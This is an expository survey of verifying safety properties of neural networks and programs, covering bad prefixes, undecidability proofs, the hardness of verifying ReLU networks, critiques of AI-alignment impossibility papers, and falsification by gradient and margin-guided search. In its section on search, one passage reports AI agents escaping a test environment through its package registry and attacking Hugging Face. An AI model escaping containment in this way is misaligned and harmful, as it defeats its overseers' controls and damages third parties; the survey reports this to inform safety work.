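# Verifying safety properties of learned systems: searching for violations and certifying their absence

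## Safety properties and the learned systems they are asked of

In computer science, a safety property is a requirement that a specified bad event never happens while a system runs. For example, a program must never put a message into a full buffer, or two aircraft at the same height must never come within 500 feet of each other. Verification tries to establish whether a system meets such a requirement, both by searching for a run in which the bad event happens and by trying to prove that no such run exists. Engineers have done both for ordinary programs since at least the 1970s. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from a trained neural network, are a newer subject for verification and a harder one, because nobody wrote the network's rules and there is no line of code to point to that is supposed to prevent the bad event.

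### Runs and bad prefixes

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the requirements on a program into two classes. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something must. Lamport was studying programs with several processes running at the same time. Their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all, so he wanted proofs instead. In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. A liveness property would be that every message eventually arrives, which needs a different kind of proof.

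Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. A state is a full description of the system at one moment. A run (they say "execution") is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the previous one by a single step. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever, so finite runs don't need separate treatment. A property is the set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property when every run it can produce is in that set.

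A property P is a safety property if, for every run outside P, there is a number i such that any run with the same first i states is also outside P. Those first i states are a bad prefix. The bad event must therefore happen at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo it. A bad prefix alone is enough to show that the system violates P.

By contrast, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P. A program that has run for a year without finishing may still finish tomorrow, so no finite record of it refutes the claim that it terminates. *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues) gives a simple example of each kind of property. The safety property "always a" fails at the first state where a is false, while the liveness property "eventually b" never fails at any particular state, since b may still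 become true later.

Most real requirements mix the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues trained a network to steer one spacecraft towards another. The safety requirement is a speed limit of about 0.2 metres per second at the dock and slightly higher further out, and a single moment of speeding violates it permanently. The liveness requirement is that the craft eventually gets within 0.35 metres of the dock along each axis, so the craft would violate it only by never getting that close.

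Adding a deadline to a liveness requirement turns it into a safety property. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a benchmark in which a network has to bring a cart on a spring into a target region within five seconds. This is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a run that has not reached the region within five seconds is a bad prefix, and arriving later cannot repair it. Since few people would accept a requirement with no deadline, safety properties cover more of what engineers want than the phrase "nothing bad happens" suggests.

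In another way, safety properties cover less. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies every safety property about collisions. A system can also satisfy a written property while doing harm that nobody thought to specify. In this technical sense, a system is "safe" only with respect to a particular specification, which formally states the bad event and the inputs and environment over which it must not occur.

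### What a verifier returns

Search, also called falsification, is any procedure that looks for a violation. Examples include testing, adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and red-teaming of chatbots. A successful search returns a witness, or counterexample. This is a finite object, such as an input or a starting state with a list of disturbances, that anyone can replay to reproduce the violation. If a search finds no violation, there may still be one among the runs it did not try.

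Certification is any procedure that establishes that no witness exists within a stated scope, such as a small region of inputs or a fixed number of steps. The result does not apply outside that scope. Some procedures also produce a certificate, a finite object that a separate program can check to confirm the result. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains that Turing's theorem on undecidability rules out a certifier that works on every program.

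The rules of a yearly contest between network-verification tools illustrate the difference between finding a violation and certifying that none exists. Each problem, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool can report that the property holds, report that it is violated, or give up. A correct answer earns 10 points, giving up earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so they settle disagreements by requiring a tool that reports a violation to supply an input as proof. They then run the network on that input and check the output. They have no equally easy test for the answer "holds", because it is a claim about every input.

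A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the class it accepts, with a proof where the property is true and a witness where it is false. Definitions vary a little. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), for example, requires only that a complete algorithm recognise every true property as true. Soundness alone is trivial to achieve, since a program can answer "unknown" to everything, and so is completeness in this narrower sense, since a program can answer "holds" to everything. It is hard to achieve both on networks of a useful size in the time available.

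When tool builders have to give up either soundness or completeness, they normally give up completeness. Many fast verifiers compute a set that is certain to contain all of a network's possible outputs but may also contain outputs the network cannot produce. If nothing in this set violates the property, the verifier can safely return "holds". If something does, the network may or may not be able to produce it, so the verifier ends in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, even where the property is true. A complete verifier can also return "unknown" if it reaches its time limit. In both cases, the result is not evidence that the system is safe or unsafe.

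### A network as a function

The networks in most of this work are simpler objects than their reputation suggests. Once training has finished and the weights are fixed, a network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The commonest choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

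ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the toy function ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 as an illustration, which is flat at 3 until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs with slope 2. A large ReLU network is a similar function in many dimensions, made of flat or sloping linear pieces joined at creases. Each piece is easy to reason about, but the whole function is hard to reason about because there can be so many pieces and because training put the creases wherever they helped to fit the data.

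The network's mathematics is fully known, so verification does not have to treat the network as a black box. But the weights have no visible connection to a purpose. In an ordinary program, a person can read the line that stops the producer from adding to a full buffer, and a proof can start from that line. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view of networks as programs that "emerge from data via training". A safety property, however, covers inputs that were never in the data, so good behaviour on the training examples does not imply that the property holds.

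### The one-pass question

Researchers put two questions to such a network, and results about one are easily taken for results about the other. The one-pass question concerns a single use of the network, from input to output. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state it in the standard form:

for every x in C, is h(x) > 0?

Here C is a region of inputs, and h(x) is computed from the network's output f(x) and is positive exactly when that output is acceptable. A counterexample is an x in C with h(x) ≤ 0.

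The usual example is the robustness of an image classifier. Given an image that the network labels correctly, let C contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount ε. Let h(x) be the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. If h stays positive throughout C, no alteration of that size can change the label. This result covers only the neighbourhood of one image. People would like to know that a network recognises every picture of a pedestrian, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise mathematical description of the inputs a network will meet. Specifications therefore describe small regions around known examples instead, and a faster verifier would not remove this limitation.

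When the inputs are physical measurements, the specification can be closer to what people care about. The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers replaced a very large lookup table with 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 units. The networks take in the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and give one of five advisories: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or "clear of conflict", which means do nothing. One of the properties the engineers wrote constrains the output of a single pass through the network. It requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

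### The closed-loop question

Whether the aircraft collide depends on more than one advisory, because ACAS Xu issues a new one every second. The aircraft turns, which changes the distance and angles that the network reads as its next input. A system in which the network's output changes the state it reads next is a closed loop, and the closed-loop question is whether any run reaches a bad state, such as a collision.

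Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined that question for an early version of the networks. They made assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, advisories followed instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, they found runs that begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and end with them within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation. Each advisory in such a run is the output of one pass, but the failure comes from the sequence of advisories, so they argue that one-pass properties of the networks do not prove the system safe.

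Stating the closed-loop question precisely requires more than the network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also specifies a set of starting states, the equations that give the next state, a set of disturbances that may enter at every step, and the set of unsafe states. Its version of the question covers only a fixed number of steps, T. Proving safety at every future step usually requires an invariant, which is a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that no step leaves.

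Somebody chooses each ingredient. Sasaki and colleagues include a benchmark in which a network sets a car's acceleration ten times a second while the car ahead suddenly slows. They introduce it as a check for a collision within five seconds, but their formula is stricter and forbids the gap from falling below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. That minimum is about 52 at the start, when the actual gap is between 79 and 100. A proof of the formula would rule out a collision, but a counterexample might show only that one car followed another too closely. The benchmark also restricts the lead car's initial speed to between 32 and 32.2 and gives it a single braking command, so a proof would not cover a lead car that brakes harder.

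### A small example

A system with one number for its state is enough to show how the methods differ. Call the state x. At each step a one-unit ReLU network reads x and produces an output u, a disturbance w enters from outside, and the state changes:

u = 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

next x = 0.5x + u + w

The starting value of x is anywhere between 0 and 0.5. At each step, w can take any value between 0 and a fixed limit W, and this value can change from step to step. The bad event is x exceeding 1.

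Without the network's output or any disturbance, x would halve at every step. The network outputs 0 while x is at or below 0.75 and pushes x strongly upwards above that. This upward push represents the sort of fault that training can leave in a region with little training data. From x = 0.4 with disturbance w = 0.1, the output is 0 and the next state is 0.3. From x = 0.9 with the same disturbance, the output is 0.6 and the next state is 1.15, which is the bad event. The network's formula alone is not enough to determine whether any run from a permitted start reaches 0.9.

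The example has two versions. In version A, the limit W is 0.2 and the system is safe, meaning that no run takes x above 1. In version B, the limit is 0.4 and the system is unsafe. A witness for version B would consist of a starting value and a finite list of disturbances, which anyone could replay with a pocket calculator. No such witness exists for version A. The network is the same in both versions, so every one-pass fact about it is true of both the safe system and the unsafe one.

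## Why violations can be confirmed but safety in general cannot

In the small example, version B has a witness that anyone can replay, while version A has nothing comparable. Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute in principle, explains this difference exactly. It applies to all programs, learned or not, and rules out any method that would supply a certificate for every safe system.

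### Statements that one example can settle

Take any check that a computer can always finish, and write R(a, w) when candidate w passes the check for problem a. Two opposite statements about a are:

some w passes: ∃w R(a, w)

every w fails: ∀w ¬R(a, w)

Logicians call a statement of the form "some w passes" Σ₁ (sigma-one) and a statement of the form "every w fails" Π₁ (pi-one). According to Kang and Kim, the letters come from an older notation that wrote "some" as a sum and "every" as a product. Finding one w that passes the check is enough to prove a Σ₁ statement. A list of failed candidates proves a Π₁ statement only if the list is known to include every w.

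For a program P, a candidate is an input x together with a number of steps s. The check, Viol(P, x, s), runs P on x for s steps and reports whether the bad event has happened. The step limit matters, because without it the check might never finish. Then:

P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s)

P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

A single number can encode both x and s, so unsafety is Σ₁ and safety is Π₁. The witness for unsafety is the bad prefix in Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety.

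This argument shows only that a list of passed tests does not prove safety. Every safe program might still have some other finite certificate of its safety, and ruling that out requires a further argument.

### A program that is safe only if another never halts

The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. If all programs are numbered, we can build a program G that takes a number n and uses D to decide whether program n halts on input n. G loops forever if D's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When G runs on its own number, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong in that case.

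The finished run of a program that halts is a witness that it halts, but some programs that never halt have no checkable witness of that fact. If they all had one, a computer could solve the halting problem by alternating between searches for the two kinds of witness until it found one.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, carries this over to safety. The setting is a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The forbidden action is opening a safe. For any machine M and input w, consider a program that does the following:

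1. Simulate M on w, with no outside effects.
2. If the simulation halts, open the safe.

This program is safe exactly when M never halts on w. A certificate of its safety would therefore certify that M never halts on w, and no system of checkable certificates covers every case of non-halting. Pérez-Acle credits the construction to earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

According to Kang and Kim, the construction works only if at least one program is unsafe and the simulation neither breaks the rule itself nor prevents a later violation. A ban on a particular action normally meets these conditions, but a rule against running for more than an hour does not, because the simulation may itself take longer than that.

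A program's safety can be hard to verify even when its code is easy to read. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. It passed every test of up to a million steps. A control program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

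### Adding a better source of guesses

Modern AI agents use a trained model to propose an exploit or a proof, rather than trying candidates in numerical order, and an ordinary program checks the proposal. Kang and Kim prove that no proposer, however good, can get around Turing's result.

The loop takes a program and tries a fixed budget of candidates, which may depend on the program. It answers "unsafe" at the first success and "no violation" if every candidate fails. An answer of "unsafe" is always correct, because a candidate has passed the check. But "no violation" is wrong for infinitely many programs. If it were wrong for only finitely many, a new procedure could look those programs up in a table and run the loop on all the others. That procedure would correctly sort every program into safe or unsafe, which is impossible.

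The proof assumes only that the proposer is a computable procedure that always returns a candidate, so it covers both a plain enumeration and a model trained on every exploit ever written. Removing the budget does not help either. If the proposer eventually tries every candidate, the loop will find every violation that exists, but it will run forever on a safe program.

A better proposer changes the order of the candidates, which can matter a great deal in practice because the search finds more violations within a given budget. The theorem does not quantify this gain. Errors can also be rare even if there are infinitely many of them, and Pérez-Acle's simulations of random programs suggest that the hard cases are rare unless someone constructs them.

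How much harm a failed search does depends on who is relying on it. A mathematician looking for a proof and an attacker looking for an exploit both want a Σ₁ statement, that the thing they are looking for exists. If the mathematician's search fails, only time is lost. A defender wants the Π₁ statement that no exploit exists, and is already acting as if it were true. In July 2026, agents built on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kang and Kim recount that OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out through its package registry by chaining vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

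### Requirements with no confirmable side

Violations of safety can at least be confirmed, but Pérez-Acle proves that this is not true of violations of two other common requirements. Confidentiality requires a program to publish the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1. Response requires it to answer every input eventually.

For response, two programs make the point:

- On input n, the first simulates M for n steps. If M has halted by then it loops forever, and otherwise it answers. It answers every input exactly when M never halts, so no method can confirm every case of compliance.
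- The second ignores its input, simulates M and answers only when the simulation halts. It violates the requirement exactly when M never halts, so no method can confirm every violation.

Confidentiality fails in a similar way. A program might publish 0 immediately when the secret is 0, but wait for M to halt before publishing 0 when the secret is 1. If M never halts, the missing publication is a leak. The result depends on choosing an observer who ignores timing and so cannot distinguish a missing publication from a late one.

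As with the cart on a spring, adding a deadline turns response into a safety property, whose violations can be confirmed.

Pérez-Acle also gives a general rule for requirements about visible behaviour. A class of programs is confirmable exactly when membership depends only on matching some finite record from a list that a computer can generate. Every requirement classes a program that runs forever without doing anything visible as either compliant or a violator. The rule implies that whichever class contains this program can never be fully confirmed, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

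Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Compliance with such a rule can be confirmed, but it would not show that the action that follows is harmless.

### What a time limit buys

If only the first T steps matter, safety is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps and watch for a violation. One could still hope for a checker that reads the code and answers much sooner.

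Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this for every program and always be right. Given a checker D, build a program d that contains its own code, which a standard construction allows:

1. Run D on d, with the time limit T.
2. If D's verdict is "permitted", open the safe.
3. If the verdict is "forbidden", stop.

If the checker reaches a verdict on d while d still has time to act, the verdict is wrong. After "permitted", d opens the safe within the limit, and after "forbidden", it does nothing. A checker that is always right must therefore take so long over d that d has no time left to act. That means about T steps, up to a constant factor, if simulating a program takes only a constant factor more steps than running it. The code of d barely grows with T, because it only has to store the digits of T. With a limit of a billion steps, a very short program can make the checker run for roughly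 a billion steps.

Pérez-Acle ran eight checkers against programs built to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the full limit was always right, while the other seven, including one that simulated half the limit, were always wrong.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a similar bound for deciding whether a program halts within T steps. A system that never makes a false claim, but is allowed to answer "don't know", must give that answer on one particular program unless it runs for nearly T steps.

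A pre-execution check that must always give a correct verdict therefore cannot, in the worst case, be much faster than running the program in a sandbox for the whole time limit. Fast checkers avoid this bound by abstaining on some programs, which makes them sound but incomplete. The theorem does not limit their average speed.

### Lists that admit enough

A gatekeeper rarely needs a verdict on every program. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the smaller set that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. It is enough to have a checkable list A with

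O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper must admit every program in a set O and reject every program outside P, the set of safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do both exactly when some decidable set A contains O and is contained in P. No such set exists if O contains every safe program, but the task may be easy if O is narrower. For example, a program whose text contains no instruction for the forbidden action is safe whatever else it computes, and a gatekeeper can check for that by reading the text.

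Two existing mechanisms admit only programs that are proved safe. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, checks small extension programs before they run there and rejects any it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its own safety. The system receiving the program only has to check that proof, so the harder work of producing it falls to whoever wrote the program.

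Every such certifier fails to certify some safe programs, and at least one of them is not much longer than the certifier itself. Pérez-Acle constructs this program, which searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound certifier can never issue that certificate, so the program searches forever and never opens the safe. It is therefore safe but has no certificate. Adding it to the list of certified programs produces a new certifier, which fails to certify some other safe program.

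A crude list can also leave out far more safe models than theory requires. Pérez-Acle classified every model of a certain kind with three to five states and compared the exact answers with those given by the rule "no forbidden action anywhere". The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. These models are small enough to classify exactly, so the omissions result from the crude rule, not from undecidability.

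### One program, or one finite machine

These theorems leave open whether a particular system can be proved safe. Undecidability means that no single procedure can decide safety for all programs, and Kang and Kim warn against reading it as a ban on proving one program safe. Such a proof is finite, so looking for it is a Σ₁ search, even though the statement it proves is Π₁. The proof usually relies on an invariant, which covers every future step without following any run. The search can fail, because unsafe programs have no such proof and, in any given formal theory, some safe programs have none either. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system so that a proof exists before deployment, instead of building it first and hoping to prove it safe later. The proof's guarantee also depends on other conditions, such as a correct proof checker.

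Another objection is that real computers are finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it takes no new input and runs for 2ⁿ steps without a bad event, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. Its safety is therefore decidable, and Turing's theorem, strictly speaking, does not apply.

The objection is correct, but it gives very little practical help. A machine with 300 bits of memory can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and listing them all at a billion billion states a second would take more than 10⁶⁴ years. The time-limit argument also rules out a general shortcut. Pérez-Acle sets T to 2ⁿ and shows that a checker that is right about every n-bit program must take on the order of 2ⁿ steps on some of them. The checker must also use at least roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability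 of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting regress, in which each computer needs a much larger one to check it.

These requirements apply to a checker that must handle every program of a given size. A particular 300-bit machine might have an invariant that fits on one line.

### A fixed network on a bounded region

The one-pass question about a neural network is also decidable, because a feed-forward network performs a fixed amount of computation and always halts. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has L bits, a computer could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs, and they call the problem decidable but intractable.

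A less wasteful method works through the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Once it is fixed which units pass their input through and which output zero, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can quickly check that case for a violation. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are at most 2³⁰⁰ cases, although many cannot occur.

No known verification method avoids exponential growth in running time on every network. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the standard result of Katz and colleagues (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed violation is therefore quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. In this finite setting, too, violations and safety differ, because every violated property has a short witness, but nobody knows of equally short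 certificates for every property that holds, and most complexity theorists doubt that they exist.

For some other architectures, the worst case is harder still. One example is the unique-hard-attention transformer, an idealised version of the networks behind language models in which each attention unit draws on exactly one position in the text. Großmann also cites a proof that verifying simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the problem is decidable but can require memory exponential in its size.

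A network in a closed loop can run for any number of steps. In version A of the small example, the network is a single unit and each step is trivial to compute, but a proof of safety has to cover lists of disturbances of every length. A language model that writes and runs its own programs raises a different problem. Even if the model is a fixed function on bounded inputs, the programs it writes can include those used in the halting argument.

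### Impossibility claims about AI

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use these theorems to argue that nobody can verify advanced AI. Most of the mathematics they rely on is old and well established, but their conclusions are often broader than their assumptions justify.

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once over an unlimited range of inputs. Half of the argument rests on the hardness results for networks and programs. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have a fixed context window and finite precision, so the result that applies to them is NP-hardness rather than undecidability.

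Agarwal's argument that safety in general cannot be confirmed is weaker than the argument that violations can, because it holds only for a verifier that does nothing but test inputs. Agarwal reasons that a fast verifier can query only finitely many inputs, so a bad system could always match a good one on all of them. But a verifier can also read the weights. In Agarwal's own example, a function outputs 1 when x exceeds a threshold θ and counts as aligned when θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that can read θ can tell whether the function is aligned without querying it.

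Agarwal's experiment does not fix this problem. A small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that computes guaranteed bounds on the output certified this for up to 49% of the region but not for all of it, and Agarwal takes the failure to confirm the theorem. But the method works from the weights and queries no inputs, so it cannot have failed for lack of queries. Its bounds may have been too loose, or the property may have been false, since the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points. An exact check would have been easy, because the 32 units divide the square into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each.

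Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that the safety of any one fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an enormous amount of computation. The argument for undecidability has to cover either all finite configurations at once or a system that can rewrite itself without restriction. No algorithm can always tell in advance whether such a self-rewriting system will still be safe after its next rewrite. The theorem as stated counts a program that never outputs anything as unsafe, whereas safety properties count it as safe, but the proof also works if such a program is counted as safe.

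The theorem's weak point is the phrase "without restriction". Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem need not apply if designers limit the permitted changes, though the system would then lose some capacity for self-improvement. A further claim is that supervision by other AI systems can never provide a guarantee, because an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and so needs a supervisor itself. Proof-carrying code is a counterexample to the premise about generality, because a proof checker can be a small, fixed program that only has to follow the proof, not reproduce the system's behaviour.

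Panigrahy and Sharan claim that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. They construct a program that runs the system on the program's own code, loops forever if the verdict is that the program always halts, and otherwise stops. An accurate system cannot return that verdict, so the program stops, and people who assume that the system is accurate can prove this. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a harmful state. But under their strict definition of human-level reasoning, a system fails if it misses a single problem, and they acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

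*The Alignment Trap* (2025) sets out five "pillars of impossibility", and one of its sections is titled "A Proof of Logical Impossibility". According to Großmann, its computational result is that checking a sufficiently expressive system against a stringent safety requirement is coNP-complete in certain settings. A coNP-complete problem is decidable, and it is hard in the same way as proving a property of a ReLU network. Großmann also argues that general guarantees of alignment are out of reach, but adds that such worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

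In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that misalignment is inevitable in any sufficiently general AI. Their experiments measure how opinions shift in ten ethical debates among chatbots, so they do not test this claim. Undecidability does not imply it either, because safe programs can exist even if no method can identify all of them. For example, a programming language can express any computation and still have no instruction for opening the safe, so every program written in it satisfies the rule.

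## Searching for violations, and what an unsuccessful search shows

A violation is easy to confirm once found, but a few violating inputs may be hidden among an enormous number of harmless ones. Trying inputs at random works when violations are common, but when they are rare, a searcher needs some indication of which inputs come closer to a violation.

### Projected gradient descent

For a single pass through a network, calculus supplies that indication. The one-pass question asks whether h(x) > 0 for every x in a region C. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of h, a list of numbers showing how fast h rises as each entry of the input increases. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the input alone. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adjusts the input and leaves the weights alone:

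1. Pick a random starting point x in C.
2. Compute the gradient of h at x.
3. Move every entry of x by a small amount α in whichever direction lowers h.
4. If x is now outside C, replace it with the nearest point in C. When C lets each pixel change by at most ε, this means setting any pixel that has moved too far back to its limit.
5. If h(x) ≤ 0, stop, because x is a witness. Otherwise return to step 2, and after a fixed number of rounds restart from a new random point.

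Steps 2 to 4 fit on one line:

x ← proj_C(x − α · sign(∇h(x)))

Descriptions of adversarial attacks often have the attacker raising a "loss", which here is just −h.

The one-unit network from the small example, whose output is 4·ReLU(x − 0.75), shows why the restarts matter. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1, so that h(x) = 0.5 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75). If the search starts at x = 0.8, h is 0.3 and its slope is −4. A step of 0.25 takes x to 1.05, the projection brings it back to 1, and h becomes −0.5, which is a violation. A search that starts at x = 0.6 never moves, because the slope there is zero. Only a quarter of the starting points lie above 0.75, so a single attempt fails three times in four, and ten attempts all fail about 6% of the time.

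Real networks also have flat regions, and dips where h is still positive but every small step raises it. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with planted counterexamples that strong attacks miss.

### Turning other properties into attacks

Adversarial attacks look for an input that changes a classifier's label, but many safety properties are not about labels. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to rewrite a large class of properties so that an ordinary attack can search for their violations. Their example is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. It reads a 200-by-200-pixel camera image and outputs a steering angle S and a probability P that the drone is about to hit something. The property is that whenever P is at most 0.1, S lies between −5 and 5 degrees. The rewriting has four steps:

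1. Negate the property and split it into cases. A violation is an image with P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5, or one with P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5. Each case becomes its own search.
2. Add a layer in front of the network that stretches a cube of numbers between 0 and 1 over the permitted inputs, so that every attack searches a region of the same shape.
3. Add layers at the end that measure how far the output is from a violation. For the first case, the measure is d = ReLU(P − 0.1) + ReLU(5 − S). Each term is zero when its condition holds, so d is zero only when both do. (A tiny adjustment to the constant takes care of the difference between "greater than" and "at least".)
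4. Treat d as the score of a class called "no violation", and give the class "violation" a constant score of 0. An attack that removes the lead of the first class has found a violation.

An image with P = 0.3 and S = 2 has d = 0.2 + 3 = 3.2, and the attack searches for changes to the image that reduce d to zero. Shriver and colleagues proved that the original property holds exactly when all the rewritten properties hold, so a verifier can use the rewritten properties too. The method requires a property that combines linear inequalities over inputs and outputs, which covered 16 of the 17 sets of benchmark problems they examined. The exception was a requirement on how a cruise-control system behaves over time.

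They then compared five attacks and a random-input tool with verifiers, most of which were published in 2017 and 2018, allowing an hour for each problem. On 100 problems about two networks that steer a car from camera images, the searches found 82 violations. The verifiers found 33, all of which the searches also found. The verifiers could not run on DroNet because of its architecture, while PGD found violations of all ten of its properties. Verifiers did best on the small ACAS Xu networks, but the searches still found three violations there that the verifiers missed. The median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. Verifiers have improved much since then, and many now run an attack first and attempt a proof only if it fails.

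In this study, the random-input tool did best of the six searches on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but found nothing on the car networks, which have 30,000. The DeepFool attack found violations of 44 of 50 properties on the smaller car network and none of the same 50 on the larger one. Another attack found violations of at least 24 of those properties on the larger network, so DeepFool had missed violations that existed. Shriver and colleagues suspect that DeepFool's default settings caused it to miss them.

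### Searching through whole runs

In a closed loop, a candidate witness is a starting state and a sequence of inputs or disturbances over time, and checking it means simulating the run. Many simulators do not supply gradients, so the usual approach is to express the requirement as a single number that is negative when a run violates it, then use a general-purpose optimiser to search for a run with a negative value. The field calls this number the "robustness" of the run, but "margin" is a clearer name because the number has little to do with the robustness of a classifier.

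The margin follows the structure of the requirement, which engineers write in a language called signal temporal logic:

- For "speed is at most 120" at one moment, the margin is 120 minus the speed.
- For "always", it is the smallest margin in the time window.
- For "eventually", it is the largest margin in the time window.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two margins.
- For "not A", it is the margin of A with its sign reversed.

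A negative margin means that the run violates the requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed 120 in its first 20 seconds. Each candidate consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. In one run, the driver releases the throttle partway through, and the speed peaks at 119.6 in those 20 seconds, for a margin of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a peak of 120.2 and a margin of about −0.2, which is a violation.

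The margin is not always such a clear guide for the search. Another requirement for the same car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four. An "if" requirement holds when its condition is false or its conclusion is true, so its margin is the larger of the margins for these two cases. In a run where the engine reaches 4,500 and the speed reaches 30, those margins are 1,500 and 5. The requirement's margin is therefore 1,500, and small changes in speed do not affect it. An optimiser gets no information about speed from this margin until it has brought the engine almost down to 3,000. Requirements about gears cause a different problem. A gear is a whole number, so the margin stays constant over large regions and then jumps.

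### The violating run in version B

In the small example, the state starts between 0 and 0.5, the bad event is x exceeding 1, and the margin of a run is 1 minus the largest x it reaches. In version B each disturbance can be as large as 0.4. An optimiser working on five-step runs might try these candidates:

| Starting value | Every disturbance | Largest x | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.395 | 0.605 |
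| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.597 | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.141 | −0.141 |

The last row is the witness. The state goes through

0.5, 0.65, 0.725, 0.7625, 0.83125, 1.140625

For the first three steps, the network outputs zero and only the disturbances move the state. Once x passes 0.75, the network starts pushing, first by 0.05 and then by 0.325, and the state leaves the safe range two steps later.

Random search would almost never find this run. If the starting value and the five disturbances are drawn uniformly from their ranges, a violation requires nearly all of them to be close to their maximum at once. The probability of this is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one run in 5.6 billion. Using the margin to guide the search makes the problem easy, because higher disturbances generally lower the margin even in runs that are far from a violation.

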